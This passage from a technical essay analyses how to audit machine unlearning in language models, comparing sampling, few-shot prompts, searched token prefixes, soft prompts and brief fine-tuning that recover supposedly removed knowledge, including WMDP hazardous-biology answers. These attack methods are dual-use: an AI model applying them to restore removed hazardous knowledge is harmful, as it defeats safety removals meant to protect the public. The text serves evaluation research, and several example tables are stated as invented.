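| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. This conclusion is too strong, because the never-exposed model scored 62.2% without having learned anything about the authors. NPO's retained share at 128 tries is 47%, which is good evidence of retention. BLUR-NPO scored below the never-exposed model, so its 55.2% isn't evidence of retention. In a test on news articles, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which bus number would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The model retrained without the article also produced the right number, 669, within 64 tries.

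RULE's low score doesn't prove removal either. A model that had lost the facts would still guess some answers correctly, as the never-exposed model did. During unlearning, RULE samples answers, compares them with the truth and trains the model to avoid those that match, so it may have taught the model which answers to avoid.

### Rewording, translation and hints

Rewording a question usually supplies no knowledge if whoever rewords it doesn't know the answer. Jang and colleagues used a language model to turn the questions into conversations and poems, remove their technical terms or translate them into other languages. That model may well have contained the relevant biology, and its rewording could have leaked some of it. Any leak hardly mattered here, because none of these changes moved the ELM model far from 30%.

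The benchmark *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) includes an attack that repeats key tokens to regain the model's attention. If a question about Ilse Varnholt's birth year already names her, repeating her name adds no information about the year. Repeating a word from the answer would reveal part of the answer, so a tester should check where the repeated words came from.

Four answer options reduce the uncertainty about Varnholt's birth year from 6.64 bits to 2, so the options supply 4.64 bits. This doesn't invalidate multiple-choice tests, because the 25% chance level already accounts for it. But if the prompt also says that Varnholt was born in the 1950s and only one option is in that decade, the model can answer correctly without remembering anything about her. With three wrong options drawn at random from the other 99 years, this happens on 75% of questions.

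No formula gives the bits in an ordinary sentence, such as a remark that Varnholt started school just after the war. A tester can estimate them by giving the sentence to a never-exposed model and measuring how far its log-loss on the right year falls:

$$\text{bits supplied}\approx L_{\text{never-exposed}}(\text{no hint})-L_{\text{never-exposed}}(\text{hint})$$

Suppose the never-exposed model's average log-loss over many people falls from 6.7 bits to 4.9 when each question comes with a remark of this kind. The remarks supply about 1.8 bits per person. If the unlearned model's average log-loss is 2.1 bits with the same remarks, its weights supply another 2.8 bits.

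For this to work, the tester should compare only the probabilities of the hundred possible years. Otherwise, a prompt that merely makes the model answer with a year instead of a sentence will look as if it supplied information. The tester should also average over many people, since a vague hint can favor the right year for one person by chance.

The estimate depends on how well the never-exposed model reasons. If that model doesn't know when the war ended, the remark won't help it answer, and the tester will mistake the unlearned model's inference from the remark for retained knowledge. This is another reason to choose a control as capable as the unlearned model.

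### Few-shot examples

Solved examples in a prompt can help a model in several ways. Five questions about capital cities, each followed by the right letter, show it only the answer format. Examples giving five other people's birth years also bring up the subject that unlearning may have taught it to avoid. An example saying that Varnholt's twin brother was born in 1953 reveals Varnholt's own birth year.

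To separate these effects, the tester changes the examples and runs each version on both models. Here are some invented results for four-option questions about random birth years:

| Examples before the question | Unlearned model | Never-exposed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 25% |
| Capital cities | 38% | 25% |
| Other people's birth years | 64% | 26% |
| The same people with their years shuffled | 61% | 25% |

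The examples about capitals contain nothing about anyone's birth, so the gain from 26% to 38% comes from the format. Examples on the same subject as the questions add much more. Shuffling the answers in those examples barely changes accuracy, which suggests that they cue the subject rather than teach the model facts. The never-exposed model stays at chance level throughout, so the unlearned model's right answers must come from its weights.

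If the facts are related to each other, the never-exposed model might score 50% after the correct examples and 25% after the shuffled ones. In that case the correct examples supply information, and only the part of the unlearned model's score above 50% counts as retention.

A drawback of wrong examples is that a model may copy the pattern and answer wrongly even when it could answer correctly. If shuffling the years had lowered the unlearned model's score to 30%, the tester couldn't tell whether the examples had lost useful information or the model was imitating their mistakes. The never-exposed model also helps separate these explanations. If the right examples don't raise its score, they probably had no useful information to lose.

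Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, used background text instead of solved examples. They tested "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They gave it the first few lines of the first book or a summary of the series, then asked it to complete sentences about the characters. GPT-4 graded how much each completion revealed about Harry Potter. Both kinds of text raised the unlearned model's score and narrowed its gap with the original model.

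Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but the summaries could still have raised the scores by giving the model names and terms to repeat. The longer one names Dumbledore and explains what Muggles are. The grader was supposed to ignore references that were already in the prompt. The paper describes showing the grader the sentence to complete and the model's completion, but doesn't mention the summary. If the grader never saw the summary, a model that copied "Dumbledore" from it would have earned points for remembering him.

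*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reused this test, again to bring back knowledge that the prompt didn't provide. The test lacks a control model that wasn't trained on the books. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) compares its unlearned models with ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data didn't include the series. Giving ICLM-7B the same summaries would show how many points come from the summaries.

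Another result from Lynch and colleagues is better evidence that the knowledge remained. They asked the unlearned model short trivia questions, without a summary or answer options, and it did slightly better than the original model. Unlearning had discouraged it from writing Harry Potter text but had apparently done little to stop it from answering questions.

Few-shot examples can also fail on a model that still holds the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied models whose scores had collapsed on both the forget set and the retain set, often after many unlearning requests in a row. Five solved examples from the forget set didn't restore these models, nor did jailbreaks or rounding the weights, but a short period of further training did. The researchers argue that attacks that barely change the weights can't repair the model's damaged internal signals.

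The failure of rounding here is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results. Rounding undoes small changes to the weights, but repeated unlearning can add up to large ones. In their experiments, gradient ascent without any protection for the retain set also destroyed the model's answers, and 4-bit rounding restored none of them.

Neither result settles whether these models kept the facts. Further training may have re-taught them the facts, and the five examples may have failed because the models were too damaged to use them, even if the facts were still in the weights. The tester can check for such damage by inventing a person, stating the person's birth year in the prompt and asking for it. If the model can't repeat the year, a failed few-shot attack is very weak evidence that the facts are gone.

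### When the prompt contains the knowledge

In the extreme case, the tester puts all hundred birth years in the prompt. A model that was never exposed to them will then answer nearly every question correctly, so the unlearned model can't score much higher. The test then measures whether a model can find and repeat a fact in its prompt.

Shumailov and colleagues call the reintroduction of knowledge through the prompt "ununlearning". Their definition covers knowledge that a model never learned as well as knowledge that a developer removed, so successful ununlearning can't be evidence of retention. The prompt doesn't have to contain the answer, because a model can build it from basic facts. They call these facts "axioms" and the concepts built from them, such as that of a tiger, "theorems".

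Prompts that state the answer can give evidence about the weights only if the tester compares them with prompts that state other answers. The tester states a different birth year for Varnholt in each of a hundred prompts and asks the model to repeat it. A never-exposed model should repeat them all about equally well. If the unlearned model repeats 99 of them but fails to repeat 1953, its weights must contain something about that year. The unlearning may have put it there, by training the model not to write 1953 after her name. An attacker who didn't know her birth year could learn it from this test.

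Ununlearning matters to a company that offers a model to the public, even though it is not evidence of retention. If users can find the missing knowledge elsewhere and paste it in, the model can help them apply it. They still have to find it first, which may be difficult if it is rare or hard to recognize. The company should therefore test how much a user has to supply before the model becomes useful, and a model that never had the knowledge is again the right comparison.

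Shumailov and colleagues admit that the filters they recommend have limits too, because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context. They also consider teaching a model that certain knowledge is forbidden, but this requires developers to foresee the harmful uses. Such a model's refusal to give a particular chemical recipe can also help a malicious user work out which recipes are dangerous.

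## Optimized inputs: how much information a searched prompt can hold

A tester can read a summary of the Harry Potter books in a prompt and see which names it reveals. The tester can't check an optimized input this way, because it looks like nonsense even when it elicits the right answers. Instead, the tester has to estimate how much information the input can hold, and then how much the search could have put there.

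### Strings and vectors

A language model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers it looks up in a table. The smallest Llama 2 model's table holds 4,096 numbers for each of 32,000 tokens. An optimized string is a sequence of entries from this table. The search swaps one token for another, keeps the swap if the target answer becomes more probable, and repeats this many times. Anyone can type the finished string into a chat window.

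An optimized vector, or *soft prompt*, bypasses the table. Gradient descent adjusts the vector's 4,096 numbers directly, so it usually doesn't match any token. Using a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals, so people who download published weights can use one but ordinary chatbot users can't.

Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, and setting 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. Ilse Varnholt's birth year needs only 6.64 bits, so even a single token can hold it. If a search uses "1953" as its target, it can probably find an input that makes a model that was never exposed to the fact answer "1953". The input then contains the answer in a form that only the model can use, so the model's response is not evidence about what its weights contain. It is less obvious whether one input could hold the answers to a whole test.

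### Can 100 tokens hold the answers to 1,273 questions?

Feng and colleagues raised this question about the search that Łucki and colleagues built. The search finds a single 100-token prefix, which the tester puts before every biology question in WMDP. The prefix raised an RMU model's accuracy from about 30% to nearly 55%.

With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prefix has room for

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

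For the answers, Feng and colleagues round the 1,273 questions up to 1,300 and count two bits for each right answer:

$$1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times 0.55\approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

Since the answers would just fit, they argue that the prefix may already contain enough information to produce them.

The second figure is too high because it ignores guessing. A model that had 55% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 66%. To score 55%, a model needs only 520 answers, or 1,040 bits, since it can expect to guess 195 of the other 780 correctly.

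Even 1,040 bits is more than the minimum. A key that is slightly unreliable on every question can be much shorter than one that gives some answers perfectly and omits the others. Rate-distortion theory, which deals with imperfect copies, gives the minimum size. The following calculation is not from Feng et al.

Before seeing the key, the model faces two bits of uncertainty per question. A key with accuracy $a$ leaves some of that uncertainty in place. The model doesn't know whether the key is right on a given question, which costs $h(a)$ bits, and if the key is wrong, any of the other three options could be correct. The key must therefore supply at least

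$$R(a)=2-h(a)-(1-a)\log_2 3,$$

$$h(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

At 25% accuracy this comes to zero, as it should for guessing. At 55%,

$$R(0.55)=2-0.993-0.713\approx 0.29 \text{ bits}.$$

For 1,300 questions that is about 380 bits, which would fit in 26 tokens. The refinement strengthens the concern, because the prefix can hold about four times the information needed.

However, a model can't use every bit of a prompt. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how many searched tokens were needed to make a small model, Pythia-70M, produce randomly chosen tokens. The search tried the whole vocabulary at each prompt position in turn, and it needed about 8 prompt tokens for every output token. At that rate, a 1,500-bit prefix controls about 180 bits of output, enough to raise a guesser's score on the biology test to about 45%, but not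 to 55%.

The rate may not carry over to Zephyr-7B, which has a hundred times as many parameters, or to a better search. Making one prefix work on more than a thousand different questions is also harder than forcing a single output. So the capacity estimate doesn't settle whether the prefix contains an answer key.

### What the search had access to

Capacity is only an upper limit. A blank notebook has room for all hundred birth years, but somebody who doesn't know them can't write them down. In the same way, a searched prompt can contain only information that the search had access to:

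$$\text{bits supplied}\le\min(\text{room in the prompt},\ \text{bits available to the search}).$$

The search by Łucki and colleagues used six questions, whose answers hold 12 bits of information. By the formula above, any 12 bits about the answer key could raise a guesser's accuracy on 1,273 questions from 25% to about 30% at most. The six answers therefore can't explain a score of 55%.

The search also used the unlearned model's weights. If the answers in the prefix came from those weights, the model had retained them, and the test has correctly found retention.

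The original model is the more serious possible source of leaked answers. The search favors prefixes that bring the unlearned model's internal signals closer to the original's, so information about every answer could pass from the original model into the prefix.

The route is narrow. The search compares the two models only on the prefix and the few questions it uses, and the original's signals on six questions probably reveal little about the answers to the other 1,267. A more natural explanation is that this comparison helps the search find a prefix that switches off RMU's disruption. But that is a judgment about plausibility, and a tester can check it by changing the reference model:

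| Model under attack | Reference model in the search | Likely source of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Never-exposed | The unlearned model's weights |
| Matched control | Original | The original model, or repaired damage |
| Matched control | Never-exposed | Repaired damage, question format or inference |

If the matched control does much better when its reference is the original model than when its reference is the never-exposed model, the original is supplying answers. The test works best with invented facts, because all the models can then be derived from the same released model, which makes their internal signals comparable. Two models trained separately from scratch may represent the same text in unrelated ways, in which case pulling one model's signals toward the other's would make little sense.

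For a model like Zephyr, it is easier to drop the comparison with the original model and search again. If the new prefix still raises the score to 55%, the search didn't need the original model. A lower score would be ambiguous, because the original model might have supplied either answers or useful guidance for the search.

### The prefix from an overfitted model

Feng and colleagues support their estimate with the experiment in which a prefix found on an overfitted Llama model raised the ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The answers to the seven questions amount to 14 bits, but the search had access to far more information than that, because it used the overfitted model's weights throughout and that model had trained on the entire biology test.

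The prefix may have contained answers from those weights, or it may only have helped the ordinary model use what it already knew. It may even have improved only the choice of letters on multiple-choice questions, since a similar prefix barely helped an unlearned model that had to write out its answers.

Feng and colleagues needed to run the same search on a model that hasn't trained on the test answers, but they report no such control in the main text or the appendix.

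A false answer key would give a still clearer result. The tester could overfit another copy of the model to the same questions with shuffled answers, search for a prefix on that copy, and give the prefix to the ordinary model. If prefixes carry answers between models, the ordinary model should choose the false answers more often than before, which wouldn't happen if the prefix only helped it use its own biology knowledge better.

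### How much one vector holds

Soft prompts can hold much more information than strings. Fort also optimized the vectors that the model computes from its first few tokens, which amounts to using a soft prompt. On Pythia-70M, one optimized vector determined about 24 random output tokens, compared with about an eighth of a token for each searched token. On three larger Pythia models, one vector determined between 70 and 130 tokens.

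Most of this difference comes from the number of bits the attacker controls. Strings were more efficient per bit, using about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with about 22 for vectors. Fort suggests that this is because the model was trained on tokens, not on arbitrary vectors.

A vector can also influence output many tokens later. On Pythia-70M, inserting up to 100 tokens of unrelated text between the vector and the output made no visible difference, and after 2,000 tokens the vector could still determine about eight output tokens. A soft prompt can therefore supply the answer even when a long question follows it.

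Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested how much text one vector can store. They froze a language model, picked a passage, and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced the passage with more than 99% of its tokens right. They repeated this for each passage:

| Model | Longest passage from old books | Longest passage of random words |
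|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 tokens | 139 tokens |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens |

Llama 3.1 also reached 1,568 tokens on fan fiction published after the models' release, so it made little difference that the old books may have been in the training data. The vector supplied the text, and the model contributed only its general ability to predict English. A single vector still held 792 tokens of random words, which that ability does little to predict.

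The vector's capacity on Llama 3.1, measured by how far it lowered the model's uncertainty, was about 4,500 to 4,900 bits for all three kinds of text. That is only about 7% of the 65,536 bits in the vector. Even so, one vector could in principle hold either the hundred birth years in Varnholt's forget set, which take 664 bits, or all the answers to the WMDP biology questions, which take 2,546.

But reciting a list in order is easier than finding the right entry for each question. Fort found that when one vector must force different outputs in several contexts, the contexts share its capacity, so eight of them get about an eighth each. If this held for 1,273 contexts, about a dozen vectors on a model such as Pythia-2.8B could force the right letter on every biology question. This estimate is a long extrapolation, because he tested only up to eight contexts, and it assumes that the search is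 given all the answers.

A soft prompt's capacity grows almost in proportion to its number of vectors. Kuratov and colleagues stored 7,168 tokens in 16 vectors on the smaller Llama model. A tester who trains a 20-vector soft prompt to produce the answers therefore can't argue that the prompt was too small to hold them.

### Prompts fitted to the answer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the answer is the target. For each question about TOFU's fictitious authors, they placed soft-prompt vectors after the question and adjusted them until the model produced the answer. If 3,000 steps weren't enough, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. These are the average numbers of vectors needed:

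| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never-exposed | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Original | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers allowed 10,000 steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

In the first two rows, the original model, which had trained on these answers, needed about as many vectors as a model that had never seen them. The test misses knowledge that the original model is known to have, so it can't show whether an unlearned model has kept any.

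Soft prompts can also make a model output random text. Chen and colleagues chose characters at random from a set of 94 and found that one vector could force a string of 150, which is about 980 bits. That is longer than any text in TOFU. With ten vectors they forced more than 400 characters, and the limit may be higher. Because the strings were random, the information in them must have come from the soft prompts and not from training data.

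Chen and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are too powerful for auditing unlearning. Their conclusion is right for prompts fitted to the answer, but it doesn't cover every soft-prompt test, because some searches never use the answer.

### Prompts fitted without the answer

*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) attacked "Who's Harry Potter", the unlearned model that Lynch and colleagues also tested. The researchers wrote 55 questions with short answers, such as the name of Harry's godfather. They then optimized vectors to make the model begin its reply cooperatively, for example with a sentence about who the godfather is that stops before the name. They checked by hand that these openings didn't reveal the answers.

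The search used only the questions, the openings and the unlearned model. However much information the vectors can hold, the name Sirius Black can't have entered them through the target, though it could have in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

| Procedure | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original model, asked once | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, asked once | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
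| Unlearned model, best soft prompt | 30.9% |
| The same kind of prompt on unseen questions | 28.6% |
| Soft prompt combined with random sampling | 38.2% |

Schwinn and colleagues tried a separate prompt for each question and one prompt shared by all of them. The shared prompt did better, and adding vectors generally made the results worse. If the prompts themselves contained the answers, adding vectors and fitting a prompt to each question should have improved the results.

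The 28.6% comes from a shared prompt that the researchers fitted on a quarter of the questions and tested on the rest. This is evidence that the model retained the knowledge, because the search used nothing about the test questions. But the score is probably 12 right answers out of 42, so it is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and it is the best result from several settings. When the researchers fitted the prompt on half of the questions, the best score on the other half was 17.9%.

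The scoring method exaggerates how much the unlearned model retained. The researchers generated an answer after each of 100 optimization steps and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. For the 30.9% result, they also read out answers from the model's intermediate layers, which gives about 3,200 attempts per question on a model with 32 layers. The combined attack scored higher than the original model, 38.2% to 34.5%, but this comparison is misleading because the original model got only one attempt per question.

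Random sampling did almost as well by this measure without any optimized input, but the soft prompts did better per attempt. When they triggered the cooperative opening, 9.7% of the answers were right, compared with 3.6% for random samples. Some of this advantage may come from the opening, which the researchers placed before the model's answer. A run with the same opening and no optimized vectors would show how much the vectors added.

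Schwinn and colleagues also tested on TOFU, using "Sure, the answer is" as the opening for every question. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its word overlap with the correct one. Soft prompts raised the score from 0.28 or 0.26, depending on the unlearning method, to about 0.5. Soft prompts scored nearly as high on unseen questions.

These TOFU results are weaker evidence than the Harry Potter names. Keeping the best of 100 answers helps even a model that only guesses, as Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU showed, and Schwinn's group did not have a model that had never seen the data for comparison. Guessing is much less likely to produce "Hogsmeade" or "Aragog". The Harry Potter experiment is good evidence that the unlearned model kept some of these names, but not a good measure of how many.

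### The adversarial compression ratio

Another approach accepts that the search uses the answer, and asks whether the prompt is too short to have supplied it. The adversarial compression ratio, from Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, is

$$\text{ACR}=\frac{\text{tokens in the target text}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it}}.$$

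If a five-token string makes a model recite 40 tokens of a speech, the ratio is 8.

A ratio above 1 suggests memory because there are fewer short prompts than long texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 times as many six-token texts as five-token prompts. Each prompt produces only one text when the model always picks its most probable next token, so a randomly chosen six-token text has at most a 1 in 32,000 chance of being produced by any five-token prompt. For random tokens, the rate Fort measured corresponds to a ratio of about 0.12.

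This argument applies only to prompts made of tokens. Kuratov and colleagues used a soft prompt of just one vector to make a model reproduce 1,568 tokens of text from stories it had not been trained on.

The ratio also fails for short answers. Suppose a tester asks for Varnholt's birth year and adds one searched token after the question, chosen from 32,000 possible tokens. If each one pushes a never-exposed model toward a random year out of a hundred, about 320 of them will produce the correct year, 1953. The ratio could then be 1 or more, depending on how the year is split into tokens, even though the model has no information about her.

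Feng and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem on WMDP. They allowed up to five searched tokens after the question to make a model choose the right letter. Five tokens can hold about 75 bits, but choosing the letter takes only two. For written biology answers, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original Zephyr model and 1.25 for the RMU version. The RMU ratio is still above 1, but these answers are short, and the question before the searched tokens already narrows them down.

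Comparing the two models' ratios is more useful than comparing either ratio with 1. The lower ratio for RMU means the search typically needed about twice as many tokens to produce an answer of the same length. On chemistry questions, which the unlearning didn't target, the median was 1.67 for both models. RMU therefore made the biology answers harder to reach. To find out whether it removed them, the tester would also need the ratio for a never-exposed model.

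Predictable text causes false alarms too. A short prompt can make a model count to a thousand, which gives a huge compression ratio even if the model never memorized such a list. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore consider a different threshold for each text, such as the compression that a program like GZIP achieves. The threshold can also come from a language model that has never seen the text. This is the better baseline for unlearning, since GZIP has no built-in information about what an English sentence is likely to contain.

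Tokens don't all carry the same amount of information. A searched token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 can carry 17 bits. If ordinary English averages 4 bits per token under the model, a prompt half as long as the text can hold twice the text's information. The text stops fitting only when it is more than about four times as long as the prompt. In practice, a lower ratio of text length to prompt length may still suggest that the model retained the text, because searched prompts use their capacity so inefficiently. A tester can avoid this problem by comparing bits instead of tokens, setting the prompt's capacity against the text's total log-loss on a model that was never exposed to the text and is given the same question.

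The ratio works much better for long, unpredictable passages than for facts. Feng and colleagues mention that Schwarzschild's group found no change in the ratio for Harry Potter material after unlearning meant to remove it. Feng and colleagues recommend the ratio as a strict test for failed unlearning. A high ratio shows that the model still has a training passage memorized, but a low ratio doesn't show that unlearning succeeded.

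### Declaring what went into the search

For optimized inputs, the injection budget that Feng and colleagues propose needs more than one number, because an input with a lot of room may contain no answers, while a short one may come from a search that had all of them. Capacity and access should appear separately:

| Optimized input | Room | Answers used as targets | Other models used |
|---|---|---|---|
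| Prefix by Łucki and colleagues | 1,500 bits | Six letters, 12 bits | Original model |
| Prefix by Feng and colleagues | About 1,700 bits, if it has 100 tokens | Seven letters, 14 bits | Overfitted model, trained on the whole test |
| Soft prompts by Chen and colleagues | Up to 65,536 bits per vector | The full answer | None |
| Soft prompts by Schwinn and colleagues | Up to 65,536 bits per vector | None | None |

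Ranking these attacks only by how much information their prompts can hold would make the last attack seem as likely to have supplied the answers as the one above it, even though the search for the last attack's prompt didn't use the answers.

The tester should also report how many finished prompts they tried on the scored questions, since choosing the best of 64 by its test score adds at most 6 bits of information. That hardly matters on a test with a thousand questions, but it is almost enough to identify one birth year.

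Setting an information budget in advance is harder than disclosing it. A 50-bit limit rules out any four-token string from a 32,000-token vocabulary, because such a string can hold about 60 bits, even if the search used no answers to find it. It would be more sensible to limit which answers and models the search can access, and to use the capacity figure only where that access is uncertain.

### Prompt length as a distance

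*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses the length of a soft prompt to measure how far a model is from a behavior. The tester trains prompts with one vector, then four, then sixteen, and so on. The distance is the smallest number of vectors that brings the model's loss on the task down to a chosen threshold. If there is no natural threshold, Nordby looks for the length beyond which more vectors stop helping.

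With a prompt of four vectors, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters repeated a one-token string almost perfectly. On chess, the same model kept improving up to about 512 vectors but could still hardly play. A model with 160 million parameters struggled to produce legal moves even with 1,024 vectors, so the long prompts had mostly improved superficial features such as the format of the moves.

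In the experiment closest to unlearning, Nordby tried to use a soft prompt to make the chat version of TinyLlama simply continue text, as it had before chat training. Without a soft prompt, the chat version had a loss of 2.334 on ordinary web text, compared with 2.310 for the version before chat training. With a 64-vector soft prompt for each version, the losses were 2.294 and 2.285. The prompts narrowed the gap by almost two thirds without changing any weights.

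The measurements are still rough. Training was sometimes unstable, most runs ended before converging, and the largest model had only 1.1 billion parameters. On one maze task, 16 vectors did better than 64 on two of the three models, which shouldn't happen if the optimizer finds the best prompt of each length. A large distance may therefore mean the search was poor.

For unlearning, the tester should measure this distance on held-out facts. Chen and colleagues measured something similar on the answers they had used as targets, and got about three vectors for every model. Suppose instead that the tester fits soft prompts to 80 people's birth years and scores them on another 20 people. If the unlearned model gets 14 of the 20 right with only one vector, the years are still in its weights and easy to retrieve. A never-exposed model should get almost none of them right, however many vectors the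 tester uses, because the search didn't use those 20 years and so couldn't encode them in the prompt.

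## Further training: relearning compared with learning for the first time

Training a model on the forget set teaches it the right answers even if its weights no longer held them, but the speed of training may show whether they did. A model that still holds most of the birth years should relearn them in fewer steps than a model that never saw them needs to learn them.

### Relearning time

*Relearning time* is the number of training steps before the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set returns to roughly the original model's level. The tester divides it by the time that a never-exposed model takes to reach the same level under the same training:

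$$\text{relearning ratio}=\frac{\text{steps for the unlearned model}}{\text{steps for the never-exposed model}}$$

Researchers who study image classifiers call this ratio the Anamnesis Index. A ratio near 1 means the unlearned model learns the facts at about the same speed as a model that never had them, and a ratio well below 1 suggests that it retained them. A ratio well above 1 means unlearning has made the facts unusually hard to learn, which may reveal that somebody tried to remove them.

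The tester also has to choose how close to the original accuracy a model must get, usually within 5% to 10%. If the margin is very wide, both models reach it almost at once and the ratio moves toward 1, while a very narrow margin can make the result depend on small fluctuations late in training.

Suppose the original model gives the right birth year for 96 of the hundred people in Varnholt's forget set, and the tester sets the target at 91. Here are invented results for two unlearning methods:

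| Training steps | Never-exposed | Unlearned by method A | Unlearned by method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 3% | 60% | 80% |
| 25 | 9% | 91% | 84% |
| 200 | 91% | 97% | 89% |
| 300 | 96% | 98% | 91% |

Method A's ratio is 25/200, or 0.125, so its model relearns the years eight times as fast as the never-exposed model learns them. Method B's model knew 80 birth years after ten steps, when the never-exposed model knew three, yet its ratio is 300/200, or 1.5, which would suggest successful removal. Some unlearned models recover quickly and then stall just short of their original accuracy, so a tester should compare the whole curves, or at least several targets.

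### When speed misleads

Deeb and Roger object that relearning time means little unless it is compared with the time a model never exposed to the knowledge takes to learn it. If an unlearned model relearns some hazardous biology in 50 steps, that is fast if learning it for the first time takes 2,000 steps, but slow if it takes 40. For knowledge from pretraining, measuring the first-time figure would require pretraining another model without that knowledge in its data.

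A comparison with false facts takes much less compute. The tester makes two copies of the unlearned model, then trains one on the true birth years and the other on the same names with newly drawn false years. If the weights hold no trace of the true years, both copies should take about the same time to learn the years they are trained on.

Unlike the relearning ratio, this comparison can also distinguish retained knowledge of the birth years from familiarity with the names. An unlearned model may have lost the years but kept some familiarity with the names, which could make it easier to learn a year for each name, true or false. Suppose the never-exposed model needs 200 steps, while one copy of the unlearned model needs 150 to learn the false years and another needs 25 to learn the true ones. The 125-step gap between the two copies must come from the true years. Traces of the true years in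 the weights may speed up relearning them or interfere with learning the false ones, but either effect shows that some trace remains.

The comparison works less well for real facts, since a model may learn a true statement faster only because it fits the model's other knowledge. The false version therefore has to be just as plausible, such as one that changes the founding year of the World Health Organization from 1948 to 1949.

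Deeb and Roger also warn that some methods deliberately slow down further training, which can hide retained knowledge. The tester can account for this with a matched control, a model that went through the same procedure but never had the facts. Suppose the unlearned model needs 250 steps and the matched control needs 2,000. The unlearned model is then relearning the facts eight times as fast as the control learns them. If the tester compared it only with an untreated, never-exposed model that needs 200 steps, the ratio would be 1.25 and the facts would appear to be gone. The tester should also search widely for a learning rate that works on each model, as Deeb and Roger did with RepNoise.

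### Five examples and more than a thousand questions

A tester can avoid relying on relearning speed by training the model on too little text to have supplied the answers. Łucki and colleagues trained a model unlearned with RMU on five examples from the retain set. Its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning.

The rise amounts to about 414 more right answers on 1,273 questions. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer rose from about 7% to about 50%, a gain of roughly 550 answers. If the training examples had supplied these answers, each example would have had to supply about 110 of them, even though it came from material that the model was supposed to keep.

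Five long passages could hold all 550 answers, since a few pages of text can carry more than the 2,546 bits in the answer key. But as with searched prompts, capacity matters less than whether the answers could have influenced the text. Nobody adjusted the wording of these examples to encode the answers, and ordinary prose mostly carries information about its own subject. Training can't create the missing information either, because the final weights depend only on the starting weights, the five examples, and choices such as the learning rate and random seed. Choosing those settings by their test score adds only a few bits about the answers.

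The five examples may still have done more than unlock hidden biology. For example, they may have restored the model's ability to use the answer options, which can raise its score without any hazardous knowledge. If a matched control trained on the same five examples reached 46%, the score from always picking the longest option, the retained share would be

$$\frac{62.4-46}{64.4-46}\approx 89\%.$$

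This calculation uses the original model's score without the extra training, but this shouldn't change the result much. Even if the control reached 55%, the retained share would still be 79%, so a control would have to score nearly as high as the original model to overturn the conclusion.

### Training on no data at all

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, attacked image classifiers that had gone through unlearning of one class, such as one kind of animal. Their attack uses no real training data, only the unlearned model and the label of the missing class.

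The last layer of such a classifier turns a list of features into a score for each class. The researchers generate random lists of features and run them through this layer. They use the lists classified with the highest confidence to represent the remaining classes, and relabel those classified with the lowest confidence as the missing class. They then retrain only the last layer on both sets and test the classifier on real images. Several unlearned models recognized the missing class again while largely keeping their accuracy on the other classes.

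Retention may not explain the whole recovery, even though random features contain no pictures of the missing class. A model may also succeed by elimination. If it learns to give the missing label to anything that doesn't fit the classes it knows, it will get some images right even if it has never seen that class. General features learned from other classes can help too.

Dehghani and colleagues run the attack on a classifier retrained without the forgotten class, much as Mandal and Gottwald did with image generators, and subtract its score from the unlearned classifier's. The unlearned classifier recovered more than the retrained one for only some of the unlearning methods. An attack that supplies no information about the forget set can therefore produce correct answers from a model that never saw that set.

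### Measuring what training adds

The argument about the five examples compares how much the training data could have taught with how much the model gained. Donoway, Joren, Roger and Leike give a way to measure the first quantity in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The tester records the model's log-loss on each training answer just before the model trains on it for the first time. Training may then continue for several passes. At the end, the tester measures the average log-loss on unseen questions of the same kind. The excess description length, or EDL, is

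$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ before training on it, $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final test loss, and $n$ is the number of training examples.

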